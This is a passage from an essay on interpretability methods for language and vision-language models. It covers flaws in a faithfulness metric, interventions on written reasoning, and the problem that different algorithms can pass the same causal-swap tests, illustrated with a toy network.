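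A more basic problem is that the faithfulness score measures whether a description is true. GPT-4o compares each difference the model describes with the real ones. Suppose a chair has turned blue, but the model internally registers that it moved. If the model writes "the chair moved", it scores zero even though it reported its own processing faithfully. It would get full marks if it guessed "the chair turned blue" for unrelated reasons. The prompt also encourages the model to invent differences, because it presents the model's own earlier count of them as fact.

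Lv and colleagues compared the text with attention maps to connect it with what happens inside the models. In some examples, the map was blank where the pictures differed. In others, it was bright there but the description was wrong. They interpret the second kind as the model overriding evidence it had perceived. But attention maps don't show what the heads retrieved, so the model may have attended to the chair without detecting its new colour.

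They also asked whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0 per cent of easy pairs and 22.8 per cent of hard ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradictions fell from 23.0 per cent on easy pairs to 12.2 per cent on hard ones. On hard pairs, the smaller model said that the pictures were the same 90.1 per cent of the time, which left it few chances to contradict itself, so the drop did not come from better reasoning.

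The proposed remedy strengthens attention to the picture, slightly weakens the feed-forward layers and favours words that depend on the relevant region. It raised the share of correct descriptions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent, but we can't tell whether the descriptions also became a better account of how the model reaches its answers.

Written reasoning is the easiest intermediate result to swap, because the researcher only has to edit the text. If a model writes "the chair turned blue" and concludes that a colour changed, she can replace the sentence with "the chair disappeared" and let the model continue. If the model now concludes that something was removed, its conclusion depended on the sentence. If it doesn't, the sentence may not have affected the conclusion, or the model may have used the pictures again to correct the mistake. Blocking attention to the pictures after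 the edit would help to separate these possibilities. The gain from written reasoning in the card problems suggests that some written steps contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Different algorithms, same test results

A researcher can do everything right, and see the swaps produce the predicted answers, but still identify the wrong algorithm. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how each one worked. Several different algorithms could match the same network under causal tests, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

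A toy network shows how this can happen. Its hidden state is three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and its output is their sum. One researcher thinks it first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$, while another thinks it first computes $b + c$ and then adds $a$. Both use a main run of (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and a donor run of (5, 7, 2).

| Hypothesis | Value swapped | Predicted output | State after the swap | Actual output |
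|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ first | 3 becomes 12 | 12 + 3 = 15 | (5.5, 6.5, 3) | 15 |
| $b + c$ first | 5 becomes 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | (1, 4, 5) | 10 |

Each researcher swaps only the direction that represents her intermediate sum, and each prediction is exactly right, as it would be for any other numbers. But the network adds all three numbers in one step and never computes either intermediate sum separately.

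Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To make a swap, a researcher needs a map of which part of the hidden state stands for which variable in the proposed algorithm. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, using the task with Mary and John described earlier. The models couldn't do the task, but the swaps still gave the predicted result 100 per cent of the time because the maps themselves had learned to produce it.

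Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps. This rules out the most extreme cases, but it assumes that models store the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without such an assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers also have to choose how complex a probe may be. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't make the answer unique, since both swaps in the toy network are linear.

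Controls can help rule out other explanations. A researcher can fit the map on some fruits and test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a model with random weights. She can also find the features before forming a hypothesis about the algorithm. Anthropic's researchers trained their features to reproduce the model's activity, not to make the capital-city swap succeed, so the method was much less likely to have created the result.

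Another test is to remove the inputs after the intermediate result has supposedly formed. If a model has worked out "Texas" and needs only that, erasing "Dallas" from the later layers should not change its answer of "Austin". In the toy network, erasing $a$ and $b$ also destroys $a + b$, because the sum exists nowhere else. This test would have shown both researchers that they were wrong. A model that also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" might give a mixed result.

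Méloux and colleagues also consider a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and how to change it. That may be enough for someone who wants to correct a model's answers, but not for the claim that a model compared the banana's colour with its usual colour, because that claim is about which algorithm the model ran. If several algorithms pass the tests, the researcher can say only that the model behaves like any of them under the swaps she tried.
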